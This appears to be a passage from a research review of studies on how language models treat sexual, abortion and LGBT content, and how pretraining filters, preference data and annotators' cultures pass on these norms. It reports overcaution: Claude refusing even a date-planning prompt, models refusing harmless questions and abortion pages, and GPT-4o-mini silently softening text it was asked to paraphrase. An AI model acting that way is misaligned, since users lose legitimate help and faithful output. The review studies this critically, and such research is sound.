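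In Lai (2025), in *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?*, the differences between companies are easier to see. Lai wrote 20 English prompts, most of which asked the model to play the user's girlfriend, at four levels from watching a sunset together to graphic sex. Lai then scored each reply from 0, for a complete refusal, to 4, for a description of sexual activity. The four models, tested in April and May 2025, followed four patterns:

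- Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all 20 prompts, including one about planning a romantic date, in nearly identical words.
- GPT-4o wrote the tender scenes. As the requests became more explicit, it proposed a milder version.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote romantic and suggestive scenes, gave mixed responses at the third level, and refused all five of the most graphic prompts.
- DeepSeek-V3 was inconsistent, writing some scenes and refusing others that were equally explicit. Sometimes it promised to keep things respectful and then wrote a sensual scene anyway.

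One mildly suggestive prompt scored 0 for Claude, 1 for GPT-4o, and 4 for both Gemini and DeepSeek.

Lai interprets the patterns as different ethical positions on sexual content. But Claude's standard refusal covered romantic as well as sexual scenes and offered help with other creative writing, so Anthropic may have been trying to stop the model from acting as a user's partner. The concern could have been emotional dependence rather than sex. Asking Claude for a love scene between two fictional characters would help separate these explanations.

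DeepSeek's replies also show why counting refusals by their wording is risky. A program that searches for phrases about respect and boundaries would count a reply as a refusal even if it contained the requested scene. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by judging each reply by the content it provided.

### Softened language and added warnings

A model can also comply but change the user's text without saying so. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 23,347 web sentences containing slurs and other offensive expressions. They asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each sentence three times, without telling it to clean up the language. It openly refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests, or about one in 300.

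Linguistics experts then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases as polite, informal, derogatory or taboo, without knowing which was which. Only 15.6 per cent of the taboo sentences were still taboo after paraphrasing, and just over half had become informal. Polite sentences hardly changed. Counting only refusals would have missed nearly all of this softening.

One of the sentences used a homophobic slur and crude slang to ask about the risk of catching HIV from oral sex. All three paraphrases dropped the slur, and two also replaced the slang with a clinical term. Replacing the slang is closer to a purity norm than dropping the slur, because the slur insulted gay people while the slang was only vulgar. Most of the expressions in the study were slurs, so it provides little evidence about how models treat erotic writing. It also lacks a human comparison, and many people would soften a slur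 if they had to reword it.

When users ask about books, models sometimes add warnings. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, chose 200 "challenged" books, which people had tried to remove from American schools or libraries, and 200 others of similar period and genre. They put 17 questions about each book to six models, four from American companies and two from Chinese ones. The models refused to answer only 30 of the 40,800 questions, but 45 per cent of the replies about challenged books contained cautionary language, compared with 33 per cent for the other books.

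The warnings appear to be linked more to sexual content than to violence. Among replies about challenged books, 88 per cent mentioned sexual content and 76 per cent mentioned violence. Among replies about the other books, 45 per cent mentioned sexual content and 86 per cent mentioned violence. The method may explain part of this pattern, because the researchers detected warnings through phrases such as "mature content" and "explicit", which people often use about sex.

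Yu and colleagues conclude that the models exaggerate how sexual the challenged books are, since only about 65 per cent of those books contain sexual content. That conclusion is doubtful because a keyword search can also count a reply such as "this book contains no sex". This would help explain why 45 per cent of replies about the unchallenged books mention sexual content when only about 5 per cent of those books contain any.

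The gap in warnings also varied with the type of question. It was widest, at 19 percentage points, when the prompt asked for a neutral library note on why people had objected to the book. A model that mentions sex in such a note may be accurately reporting the objectors' norms, which is closer to an attributed judgement than to a warning of its own. The gap was 13.5 points when a parent asked whether a 14-year-old should read the book, but the reader's age is a reason for caution in that case.

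### Sexual health, abortion and LGBT subjects

Restrictions on sexual content can also block medical and educational material. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that four of five image generators restricted a request for a person with syphilis. All except Midjourney blocked a request for a breastfeeding baby, and three restricted a request for a victim of sexual abuse. Four also restricted requests about anorexia, so a link with sex was not the only trigger.

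Older text models sometimes refused harmless requests too. Li and colleagues instructed their automatic judge with examples that include three such refusals. Claude 3 Sonnet declined to explain how to find dating apps for casual sex. Vicuna-13B, an early open model, declined to write a story in which a man gets a woman pregnant. Llama 2 declined to draft a tweet in favour of legal abortion. Answering these requests would not have helped anyone commit a crime or hurt another person, and the first two refusals are hard to explain without some norm about sex itself. But the examples illustrate a coding scheme, so they don't show how common such refusals were.

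Models can become less willing to discuss abortion without any announcement. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat the text of about 3,100 Wikipedia pages roughly every two weeks. GPT-5 refused fewer pages overall than GPT-4.1 (1.2 per cent compared with 3.9 per cent), but in early September 2025 it began refusing two pages it had previously repeated, one on the history of abortion and one on medical abortion. It cited dosages and dangerous procedures as reasons.

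GPT-4.1 began refusing more abortion pages at about the same time. When Dai and colleagues sent it the main page on abortion another 100 times, it openly refused 88 times and failed to repeat the text the other 12. It never refused a page about skilled workers. OpenAI had announced no change of policy. Texas passed a bill against abortion pills that week, but the researchers could not establish a connection to the refusals. GPT-5's stated reasons were about medical danger, so the refusals are better evidence of excessive caution than of a purity norm.

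There is less evidence that current models block LGBTQ+ subjects. A quarter of the challenged books in Yu and colleagues' study had drawn complaints about LGBTQ+ themes, and the models almost never refused to discuss any of the books. They mentioned such themes in 25 per cent of replies about challenged books and 1 per cent of replies about the others. The researchers did not report whether these themes attracted warnings independently of sexual content. None of these studies measured how often current text models refuse ordinary questions about contraception, infections or sexual problems, which matter more to most users than erotica does.

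### Websites and developer interfaces

Most of these results come from APIs, which let a program send requests directly to a company's model. People who use the company's website or app may get different responses, because the company can add hidden instructions and filters there. None of the studies systematically compared a website with its API, although Dai and colleagues found in informal trials that DeepSeek's website and API appeared to behave alike.

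To estimate what ChatGPT users would see, the same researchers counted a page as blocked if the GPT model refused it or OpenAI's separate moderation filter flagged it. The filter flagged 2.4 per cent of the pages, twice GPT-5's refusal rate. Violence accounted for 81.5 per cent of the flagged content. The filter flagged pages about television crime dramas and a passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

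This filter therefore flagged more violence than complaints about prudish AI would suggest. But Wikipedia pages on social issues contain much violence and very little explicit sex, so the figure doesn't show how the filter would rank a sex scene against a violent one. The estimate also assumes that ChatGPT blocks everything the filter flags.

DeepSeek allows a more direct check, because anyone can download the model. Lipphardt and colleagues tested the same version through the company's API and on their own computers. Soft moderation was slightly more common through the API (26.8 per cent, compared with 23.2 per cent locally), while outright refusals were about equally rare. The paper's abstract reverses this result, but the detailed figures are clear. They did not report the difference for sexual content alone.

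Some APIs block a request before the model replies. In Li and colleagues' study, this happened to 9.5 per cent of prompts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and for Grok 4.20, 3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and none for the Llama and Qwen models. The researchers left these cases out of their category rates, so Gemini and Grok may be less permissive for users than the table suggests.

### Which population does this conduct resemble?

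Models don't simply follow the norms of their developers' countries on sexual content. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused romantic scenes that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in detail. Chinese respondents to the World Values Survey consider casual sex less justifiable than Americans do. But the Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, declined between 40 and 60 per cent of Li and colleagues' sexual-content prompts, and every American model in that study except Gemini 2.5 Pro declined more.

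How models respond to these requests also varies between companies, even though their stated judgements about sex are similar. Haslett and colleagues found that all twenty of their models, Chinese and American, answered moral questions more like Americans than like Chinese people. Companies have evidently made different choices about what their models may write.

Some of this behavior matches the views of particular groups. Warning about sexual content more often than violent content resembles the priorities of Americans who challenge library books, and of American film-rating boards as Price and colleagues describe them. But the American Facebook users in Jiang and colleagues' survey ranked violent content as worse than sexual content.

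A refusal rate can't be compared directly with a survey percentage, however. About half of Americans call viewing pornography morally wrong, but a model that refused half of all erotic requests would not reflect American opinion, because it would still refuse many people who see nothing wrong with their request. If a company applies one rule to everyone to avoid offending its strictest customers, its model will be stricter than most of its users, whichever country they live in. A closer comparison would need a survey question about whether a chatbot should write a love scene for an adult, which neither Pew's 2025 survey nor the World Values Survey's list of acts includes.

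## How do training text and preference data pass on sexual norms?

Models from different American companies treat the same sexual request very differently, so the differences probably come from how each company builds its model. There is fairly direct evidence that preference data can teach a penalty for sexually explicit text, but much less evidence about where a model's opinions on homosexuality or casual sex come from.

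### Which text gets through the filters

The best-documented training text is C4, a collection of English web pages that Google researchers built and that many later models learned from. The researchers discarded every page containing any word on a public list of obscene and sexual terms. Jesse Dodge and colleagues audited C4 in 2021 and found that about half of the pages they could locate were hosted in the United States. India, which has one of the world's largest English-speaking populations, hosted only about three pages for every 100 hosted in the United States. A server's location is only a rough guide to where a writer lives, but hosting alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

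Dodge and colleagues also examined a sample of the pages that the word list had removed. Only about 31 per cent were in mainly sexual groups, and other groups covered medicine, science and law. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation. In a sample of removed pages that the researchers read, 22 per cent of those containing "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those containing "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

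A word-list filter removes text based on the words it contains, regardless of the attitude it expresses. It would keep a politely worded sermon condemning homosexuality but remove a coming-out story that quotes a slur. Several chat models nevertheless rate homosexuality 10 out of 10, so this filtering has not been enough to make them condemn it, though it could push models toward hostility to gay people.

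More recent filters rely less on single words. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes removing websites known to carry adult content, then counting "dirty words" to catch sites missing from the list. FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, was also filtered by blocking the addresses of adult sites. For another collection, Dolma, the Allen Institute for AI used a classifier trained on online comments labelled obscene. The balance of languages also remains uneven, with multilingual text making up only about 8 per cent of Llama 3's training mix.

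Filters that block whole sites keep a clinic's page on syphilis but remove whole archives of erotic fiction. A model that has seen little erotica may write it badly or avoid it, even if raters never penalised erotica. This is a guess, because these reports describe the filters but don't test how they change what a model writes about sex.

### How a 60–40 vote becomes a penalty

Preference training turns votes into scores. Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same request, then:

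probability that a rater prefers A to B = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The training program adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Each probability depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to both doesn't change it.

Suppose 100 raters compare two versions of a love scene, one explicit and one that stops before the sex, and 60 prefer the milder version. To match that split, a reward model must score the milder version higher by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. If votes on other love scenes split the same way, the model learns to score explicit versions about 0.41 points lower than milder ones.

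The language model then trains against these scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the ideal result of this training:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

A larger β lets the scores pull the model further from its old behaviour. If the model originally wrote each version half the time, the penalty of 0.41 has these effects:

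| β | Explicit version | Milder version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 12% | 88% |
| 10 | 2% | 98% |

A preference held by a modest majority of raters can therefore appear in nearly all of the model's answers. The largest value in the table is plausible, since researchers used a setting equivalent to β = 10 in one experiment described below, although real training may not reach the formula's ideal result.

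The formula also discards information about how strongly raters felt. A 60–40 split produces the same penalty whether nearly everyone was close to indifferent or 60 per cent found the explicit scene disgusting and 40 per cent strongly wanted it. The model then applies that penalty to every user, including those who would have preferred the explicit scene. If the company had recruited raters who split 60–40 the other way, the model in the last row would write the explicit version 98 per cent of the time. The choice of raters therefore matters, because their backgrounds can change their judgements.

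### What a widely used preference dataset contains

Companies rarely publish their preference data, so most audits examine public datasets. Anthropic's 2022 Helpful and Harmless dataset is among the most widely used. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) found that developers had used the dataset to train more than 200 models.

The dataset has two parts. For the helpful part, paid workers asked a model for advice or assistance and chose the better of two replies. For the harmless part, about a quarter of the data, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful of the two. Anthropic deliberately gave them no definition of harm. Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the provocations into ten topics, including sexual content, violence, theft, drugs and racist language. Some workers asked about farts and others about bestiality, but the dataset doesn't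 record how serious each request was.

Chehbouni and colleagues then read about 4,200 of the preferred replies in the harmless part. Only 11.8 per cent declined the request or explained what was wrong with it. Failures, such as nonsense or a repetition of the question, made up 44.5 per cent, and the other 43.7 per cent were harmful, but less so than the replies they were chosen over. A model trained on such choices may learn that a useless reply is safer than an explicit one.

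Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, measured the sexual content more directly by having GPT-4 Turbo label every reply in the dataset for 19 features, including whether it was sexually explicit. It labelled 0.3 per cent of the preferred replies and 0.7 per cent of the rejected ones as explicit, so about seven in ten explicit replies were rejected.

They also compared two versions of a small public reward model. One had trained only on summaries, answers to questions and synthetic instructions, and the other had also trained on the Helpful and Harmless dataset. For each version, they estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the score:

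score = baseline for the prompt + sum of (effect of feature × 1 if the reply has it, 0 if not) + error

After training on the dataset, the reward model penalised sexually explicit replies more heavily. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that preference data can pass on a norm about sexual text. The estimate holds the other labels constant, including whether the reply was harmless, so this penalty is in addition to any penalty for harm.

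This does not by itself establish a purity norm. A yes-or-no label for harm is crude, and the workers in the harmless part were trying to provoke the worst replies they could, so many of the explicit replies may have described abuse. A reward model trained on those examples could also penalize scenes between consenting adults, even if no rater objected to such scenes.

In 26 per cent of pairs, the reward model favoured the reply that the human had rejected. This happened more often when the human had preferred an explicit reply, so the exceptions that raters made for particular explicit replies were partly lost, much as the 40 votes were in the love-scene example.

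People who choose replies without such instructions can push a model the other way. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) audited seven preference datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?* and found that users of LMArena, a website where visitors vote on anonymous models, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the harmful examples, a model trained on the data became much safer with no loss of general performance. Their finding concerns refusals in general, but it suggests that a penalty on sexual content may come as much from raters' instructions as from their own tastes.

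### Raters from many countries

Two newer datasets recorded much more about the people doing the rating. PRISM came from Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Community Alignment, a project led by Meta, came from Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, who compared all three datasets:

| | Helpful and Harmless | PRISM | Community Alignment |
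|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Links choices to individual raters | no | yes | yes |

For the PRISM dataset, people born in 75 countries talked to 21 models and rated the replies from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues asked participants to discuss their values and subjects that divide their communities. Software sorted the opening messages into 22 topics, including gender and LGBTQ+ identity, abortion, and managing relationships. Researchers can select the conversations on these topics and compare the ratings given by, for example, religious and non-religious participants.

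PRISM is much less useful for studying erotic writing. Its models had instructions to reply in 50 words or fewer, which leaves little room for a love scene. The participants were English speakers, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. Since participants wrote their own messages, few of them rated replies to the same sexual question.

Community Alignment solves that last problem for some subjects. At least ten people rated the replies to each of 2,582 prompts. The raters lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. But a model wrote the preset prompts, and its instructions ruled out physical health, politics, and human and civil rights, among other subjects. These exclusions would remove many questions about contraception, abortion law or gay marriage. Raters could raise sexual topics in their own prompts, so a researcher would have to look there.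 Countries would then be hard to compare, because each person asked something different.

A more basic limit is that raters can choose only from the replies they see. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models on 60 everyday prompts and classified the replies on the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Developers often show a rater four replies at once, but on average only 15 per cent of four-reply sets from one model included any that expressed traditional values.

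A user might ask for advice on moving in with a boyfriend, and all four candidate replies might discuss rent and chores. A rater who believes that couples should marry first can only pick the least objectionable one, and the dataset will record a vote for a permissive reply.

Zhang and colleagues showed that the choice of candidate replies affects what a model learns from preference data. They had GPT-4o play a rater who always chose the more traditional reply to PRISM prompts, and varied how they generated the candidates. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the choices and checked how often its new replies were more traditional than its old ones, where 50 per cent means no change. The figure was 49 per cent with candidates from one model and 56 per cent with candidates from 21 models. It rose to 81 per cent when they asked a single model to write four replies "that represent diverse values".

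A company could therefore hire raters from Lagos, Jakarta and Cairo and still end up with a model that answers questions about sex as its predecessor did. However, the result concerns traditional values in general, and few of the everyday prompts covered topics as divisive as homosexuality. People's preferences on those prompts varied widely within each of the five countries but looked similar across them.

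When participants chose between Llama's default reply and three specially prepared ones, Americans chose the default 61 per cent of the time and Indians 35 per cent. Length, tone and language may explain part of that gap, as well as values.

### Which words and groups do reward models score low?

A public reward model will score any text, so researchers can test it directly for sexual norms. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports how ten reward models scored about 7,500 Wikipedia subjects as answers to the question of what "single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever". The paper compares the results with those from EloEverything, a website where more than 12,000 volunteers had chosen which of two such subjects they ranked higher. The table shows some of the largest differences alongside two non-sexual examples.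 A rank of 1 is the best.

| Subject | Human rank | Average rank across reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Sex | 69.5 | 2,022.5 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |

The reward models ranked sexual subjects far lower than the volunteers did, and also gave low scores to the word "homosexuals". Christian, Kirk and colleagues suspect that training for harmlessness is responsible, because a reward model can avoid mistakes by giving low scores to any word that often appears in offensive text. Their results for the word "Jews" support this. It was among the lowest-scoring answers both when they asked for the greatest thing ever and when they asked for the worst. If the low scores reflected disapproval of Jews, the word should have scored highly in the second case, so the training seems to have penalised the word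 itself.

The same may apply to sex, though wording also matters. "Sex" ranked almost 4,000 places above "Human sexual activity", which is an unusual phrase to give as an answer. Electronics also fell by nearly 3,900 places, and a moral norm is an unlikely explanation for that. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not. The comparison therefore shows that reward models tend to score sexual terms low, but not that their scores match the views of any particular population.

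Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, looked for such a population. The study gave seven public reward models multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans, on subjects including politics, science and personal relationships. Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups:

alignment = average over questions of (1 − distance between the two sets of percentages ÷ largest possible distance)

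A value of 1 means a perfect match. The models differed in how closely they matched Americans in general, but the groups they matched best were largely the same. These were people from the American South and people with less formal education. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a given group did not reliably improve its match with that group.

This is surprising because chat models' moral judgements resemble those of American liberals. If the result holds for questions about sex, later training must be producing the liberal answers in some other way. But the result may have a simpler explanation, because a reward model that barely distinguishes between the answers will spread its percentages evenly and so most resemble whichever groups are most divided. Elle also collected most of the data in 2024 and did not report results for sexual morality separately.

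Tests of prejudice are not much more informative about sexual norms. Elle used one that covers sexual orientation and eight other subjects, but the clearest weakness the models shared was on questions about disabled people. *StereoSet*, another common test, covers only gender, occupation, race and religion. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) shows why StereoSet's overall scores can mislead. Four of the five reward models it examines in detail look roughly neutral on average. But in a wider group of 16, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none preferred the opposite, while the models split evenly on race. Similarly, a reward model that favoured gay relationships and penalised erotica could appear neutral about sex overall.

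### Can experiments separate the stages?

A reward model is usually built from a pretrained language model, so it may keep norms from pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues tested this by comparing reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. They asked for the greatest and the worst thing ever in 54 ways and checked how highly each reward model ranked words related to particular values.

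The Gemma group ranked purity words higher than the Llama group did, both when the question was about the greatest thing and when it was about the worst thing. A model that valued purity should have ranked them lower for the worst thing. The Gemma models may favour this vocabulary whatever the question, rather than hold different purity norms.

The pattern was more consistent for two other kinds of words. Llama-based models preferred words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while Gemma-based ones preferred words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The underlying language models showed the same difference before any preference training.

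The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. The gap between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap, after which models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma models. Since only the starting model varied, the experiment shows that pretraining can have a lasting effect on a reward model's values. The researchers did not test whether this holds for sexual norms, which may respond differently because raters and their instructions address sexual content directly.

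Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older language models, including GPT-2, on three versions of the Helpful and Harmless preference dataset: the helpful part alone, the full dataset, and the full dataset without prompts that mentioned any of 50 identity terms. They chose old models because these had received little or no safety training, so any new caution must have come from the data. Training on the dataset could make the models refuse harmless questions, and more often for some demographic groups than for others. This may be partly because words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part of the data than in the helpful part.

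Comparisons of base models with their chat-ready versions have not settled the matter. Yu and colleagues, for example, studied how models represent purity, not whether they condemn casual sex. In none of these experiments did researchers ask both a base model and its tuned version the World Values Survey's questions on homosexuality, casual sex and prostitution. Asking them after each stage of training would show when the permissive answers appear. To find out why, researchers would also need to train copies of one base model on different preference data, then test both how the copies answer and what they are willing to write.

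### Learning from other models

Norms can also pass from one developer's model to another's. Developers often train on replies written by an existing model, because these are much cheaper than human writing. If the existing model answers questions about homosexuality warmly and politely declines to write erotica, the new model can learn both habits from its replies, even if the new model's developer never considered either subject.

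Public datasets already contain text and ratings produced by AI systems. *UltraFeedback*, which supplied preference data for one of the reward models in Elle's study, consists of ratings by an AI system. *Value Imprint* (2024) audited the values in three training datasets, one of them made from GPT-4's output. Community Alignment was designed to capture human variety, but its raters in five countries chose only between replies written by Llama 3.3, so an American company's model set the range of choices.

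Copying between models might help explain why Chinese companies' models give American-looking answers about sexual morality, but similar web text and training methods could also explain it. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could train two copies of a model on replies to the same prompts from teacher models with different sexual norms, then see whether the copies diverge. Without such a test or access to companies' training records, it is plausible but not demonstrated that models pick up sexual norms from one another.

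## Do annotators' cultures and purity concerns change what counts as unsafe?

Preference training teaches a model to produce what raters prefer, so a penalty on explicit text could depend on where the raters come from and what they value. Annotators from different parts of the world disagree about what is offensive or unsafe. But individuals differ far more than countries do, and concern about purity explains only a small part of the gap between regions. The main studies covered social media comments, chatbot conversations and generated images, not erotic writing, so they are only indirect evidence about what models learn to write.

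### Who the annotators are

Companies disclose more about how annotators compare replies than about who the annotators are. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the published documentation for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. Most of it explained the rating procedure, but it gave few details about how the companies chose and trained annotators, or how annotators' backgrounds might affect their ratings. Anthropic's older documents report that its 2022 annotators all lived in the United States and 68 per cent were White, while those for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention only "data work platforms".

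Outside pressure has had little visible effect. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave companies a point for naming the countries where their data workers were, and another for disclosing wages. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) still found most or all developers opaque about data labour. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score across all 100 indicators had fallen from 58 to 40. New indicators and newly included companies may explain part of that drop, but OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29.

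Academic datasets also often lack information about their annotators. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) checked 29 papers whose tests relied on human annotators, and 17 gave no demographic information. Only four named a place, which was always the United States, Canada or North America. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for safety datasets that recorded raters' demographics, such as age and gender, as well as their country of birth, residence or nationality. Of 1,062 candidate records, only eight qualified.

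Annotators' instructions matter as much as their nationality. InstructGPT was a 2022 OpenAI model and a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its designers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study" (quoted in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, 2026). They wrote the annotators' guide, settled hard cases in a shared chat room, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues instead told raters to give their own opinions. A Nigerian annotator rating a love scene might therefore record a Californian researcher's view when working on InstructGPT, but a personal view when working on Community Alignment.

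Annotators may apply their own values even when given detailed instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on preference training, lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow the preferences they are told to apply or their own.

### Offensive comments in 21 countries

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether culture changes ratings. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 35 social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", plus five harmless comments as an attention check. At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. The participants then completed the MFQ-2.

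On a scale starting at 0, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab region, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and the region made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed by more than chance would explain, and regional differences remained when the researchers accounted for age, gender or social status.

These differences were small compared with the differences between people. Individuals accounted for 39.5 per cent of the variation in ratings, countries for 2.9 per cent and regions for 0.7 per cent. The rest presumably reflects the comments themselves and inconsistency in how people rated them. Saakyan and colleagues later fitted a different model to the same data, in which individuals accounted for about 22 per cent of the total variation and culture for only about 1 per cent.

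The study may understate how much countries differ, because every participant reported good English and may have been more Westernised than most people in their country. The Chinese sample was also unusual, with two thirds of participants aged 30 to 50 and an average rating below 0.6, the lowest of any country. The main results held when the researchers excluded China.

Half of the comments in the *D3CODE* dataset (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) were ones whose toxicity earlier raters had disputed. Another 40 per cent mentioned a group defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the last 10 per cent used moral language. The researchers did not choose comments for their sexual content. Because they picked comments likely to divide people, the dataset will show more disagreement than ordinary text would.

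In one of the most divisive comments, the writer asked whether growing American support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changed God's law. Raters in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American regions judged it offensive overall, while those in Western Europe, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese-influenced region did not. This split doesn't separate religious regions from secular ones. Raters may have chosen the same label for opposite reasons, since a devout rater could object to the mention of adultery and a secular one to the condemnation of gay couples. A region's rating of a single comment can also be based on as few as three people, so the split may be partly due to chance.

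### How much of the gap runs through purity?

To find out why regions differed, Davani and colleagues used mediation analysis, which tests whether one factor partly explains the link between two others. For example, people in one region may take offence more easily than people in another partly because they care more about purity. To test this, the analysis checks that both offence ratings and purity scores differ by region, then estimates how much of the difference in ratings the purity scores explain.

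Two of the six moral foundations, Care and Purity, passed this test. The estimated effect through Purity was only about a fifth as large as the effect through Care, or about a third when the researchers excluded China.

The effect was also small for individuals. Among people in the same country, each additional point on the Purity scale went with an offensiveness rating 0.05 points higher, compared with 0.14 for Care. Someone with the highest possible Purity score would therefore rate comments about 0.2 points more offensive than someone from the same country with the lowest. The gap between the Arab region and Oceania was nearly twice as large. A country's average Purity score had no detectable effect of its own, although 21 countries are too few to rule out a modest one.

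Even this small link may not be about purity. The researchers tested each foundation separately, and some participants agreed strongly with the statements for all six. A person who tends to pick high numbers will score high on Purity and also rate comments as more offensive, even if their concern for purity doesn't affect their ratings.

However, the study could easily have missed a stronger link between sexual morality and judgements of sexual text. Only three of the six purity statements concern sex, and few of the comments were chosen to test that link. An annotator's views on chastity could affect their rating of an explicit scene much more than their rating of an insult about religion. Testing this would require ratings of erotic passages from people who had also answered questions about pornography and casual sex.

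The same data also show roughly whose sense of offence an existing filter reflects. Perspective API, a commercial tool that scores comments for toxicity, matched majority opinion best in Latin America and the Arab region and worst in Oceania and the Chinese-influenced region. It also agreed slightly more with people who scored high on Care. The weak match with North Americans worried Davani and colleagues because they assume North American websites are the tool's main users.

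### Cultural zones in eight safety datasets

Saakyan and colleagues asked whether culture still matters once age, gender and ethnicity are known. Their eight datasets include Davani and colleagues' comments, the PRISM conversations and the Facebook survey on harmful content by Jiang and colleagues. Another is DIVE, a set of AI-generated images from Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*. The researchers assigned each rater to a cultural zone on the Inglehart–Welzel map, such as "Confucian" or "African-Islamic", and modelled each rating as a sum:

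rating = overall average + rater's usual severity + item's usual severity + effects of age, gender and ethnicity + effect of cultural zone + error

They then removed the cultural zone, and the predictions became significantly worse in six of the eight datasets. The exceptions were DIVE and NLPositionality, where 97 per cent of the raters came from one zone.

Adding the zone brought a modest improvement, explaining on average 4.6 per cent of the differences in severity between raters. CulturalFrames, another set of generated images, showed by far the largest effect, and without it the average is about 2.7 per cent. But its raters in each culture judged a separate set of images, so differences between the images could be mistaken for differences between cultures.

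Culture can also change how gender affects ratings. Among Davani and colleagues' raters, women gave ratings about 0.26 points higher than men's in English-speaking countries, but about 0.28 points lower in the Confucian zone, which includes China and Japan. A company that balanced men and women in an American pool would therefore not learn how gender affects ratings elsewhere. The other datasets showed no clear effect of this kind, perhaps because none of them had a balanced mix of ages and genders within each zone.

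### Items that only one group calls unsafe

A small average effect can still change the verdict on particular items. Saakyan and colleagues devised a score to count such items, using the following steps.

1. Divide the raters into four groups, or quadrants, according to whether their country leans secular or traditional, and towards survival or self-expression values.
2. Count how many raters in each quadrant called the item unsafe. On most of the graded scales, any rating above "completely safe" counts.
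3. Leave out any quadrant with fewer than three ratings, or whose raters all have the same gender or age group. Where the data allow, apply the same rule to ethnicity.
4. For each remaining quadrant, estimate H, the probability that a majority of such raters would call the item unsafe. The estimate starts by treating every possible share of "unsafe" votes as equally likely, then adjusts to the actual votes.
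5. For each quadrant, calculate S, the probability that it alone would call the item unsafe:

S = H for this quadrant × (1 − H) for each of the others

The item is "culturally sensitive" if S is above 0.5 for one quadrant.

One comment in the datasets praised Uganda for "fighting back against violent homosexuality". Among raters from secular, self-expressive countries, 11 of 15 called it hateful, compared with 1 of 5 from secular, survival-oriented countries. From these votes, H is 0.962 for the first quadrant and 0.109 for the second. If only these two quadrants count, S for the first is 0.962 × (1 − 0.109), or about 0.86.

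The raters who objected here came from the more tolerant countries, but the score captures objections whichever group of countries they come from. Another comment urged the Catholic Church to "wise up". All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries called it offensive, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

The table shows results for the five datasets with enough usable items. The last column counts the items that only raters from traditional, survival-oriented countries called unsafe.

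| Dataset | Material | Culturally sensitive items | Share | Only traditional, survival-oriented raters objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | generated images | 123 of 887 | 13.9% | 85 |
| DICES-990 | chatbot conversations | 130 of 990 | 13.1% | 107 |
| CREHate | hate speech | 174 of 1,562 | 11.1% | no usable ratings |
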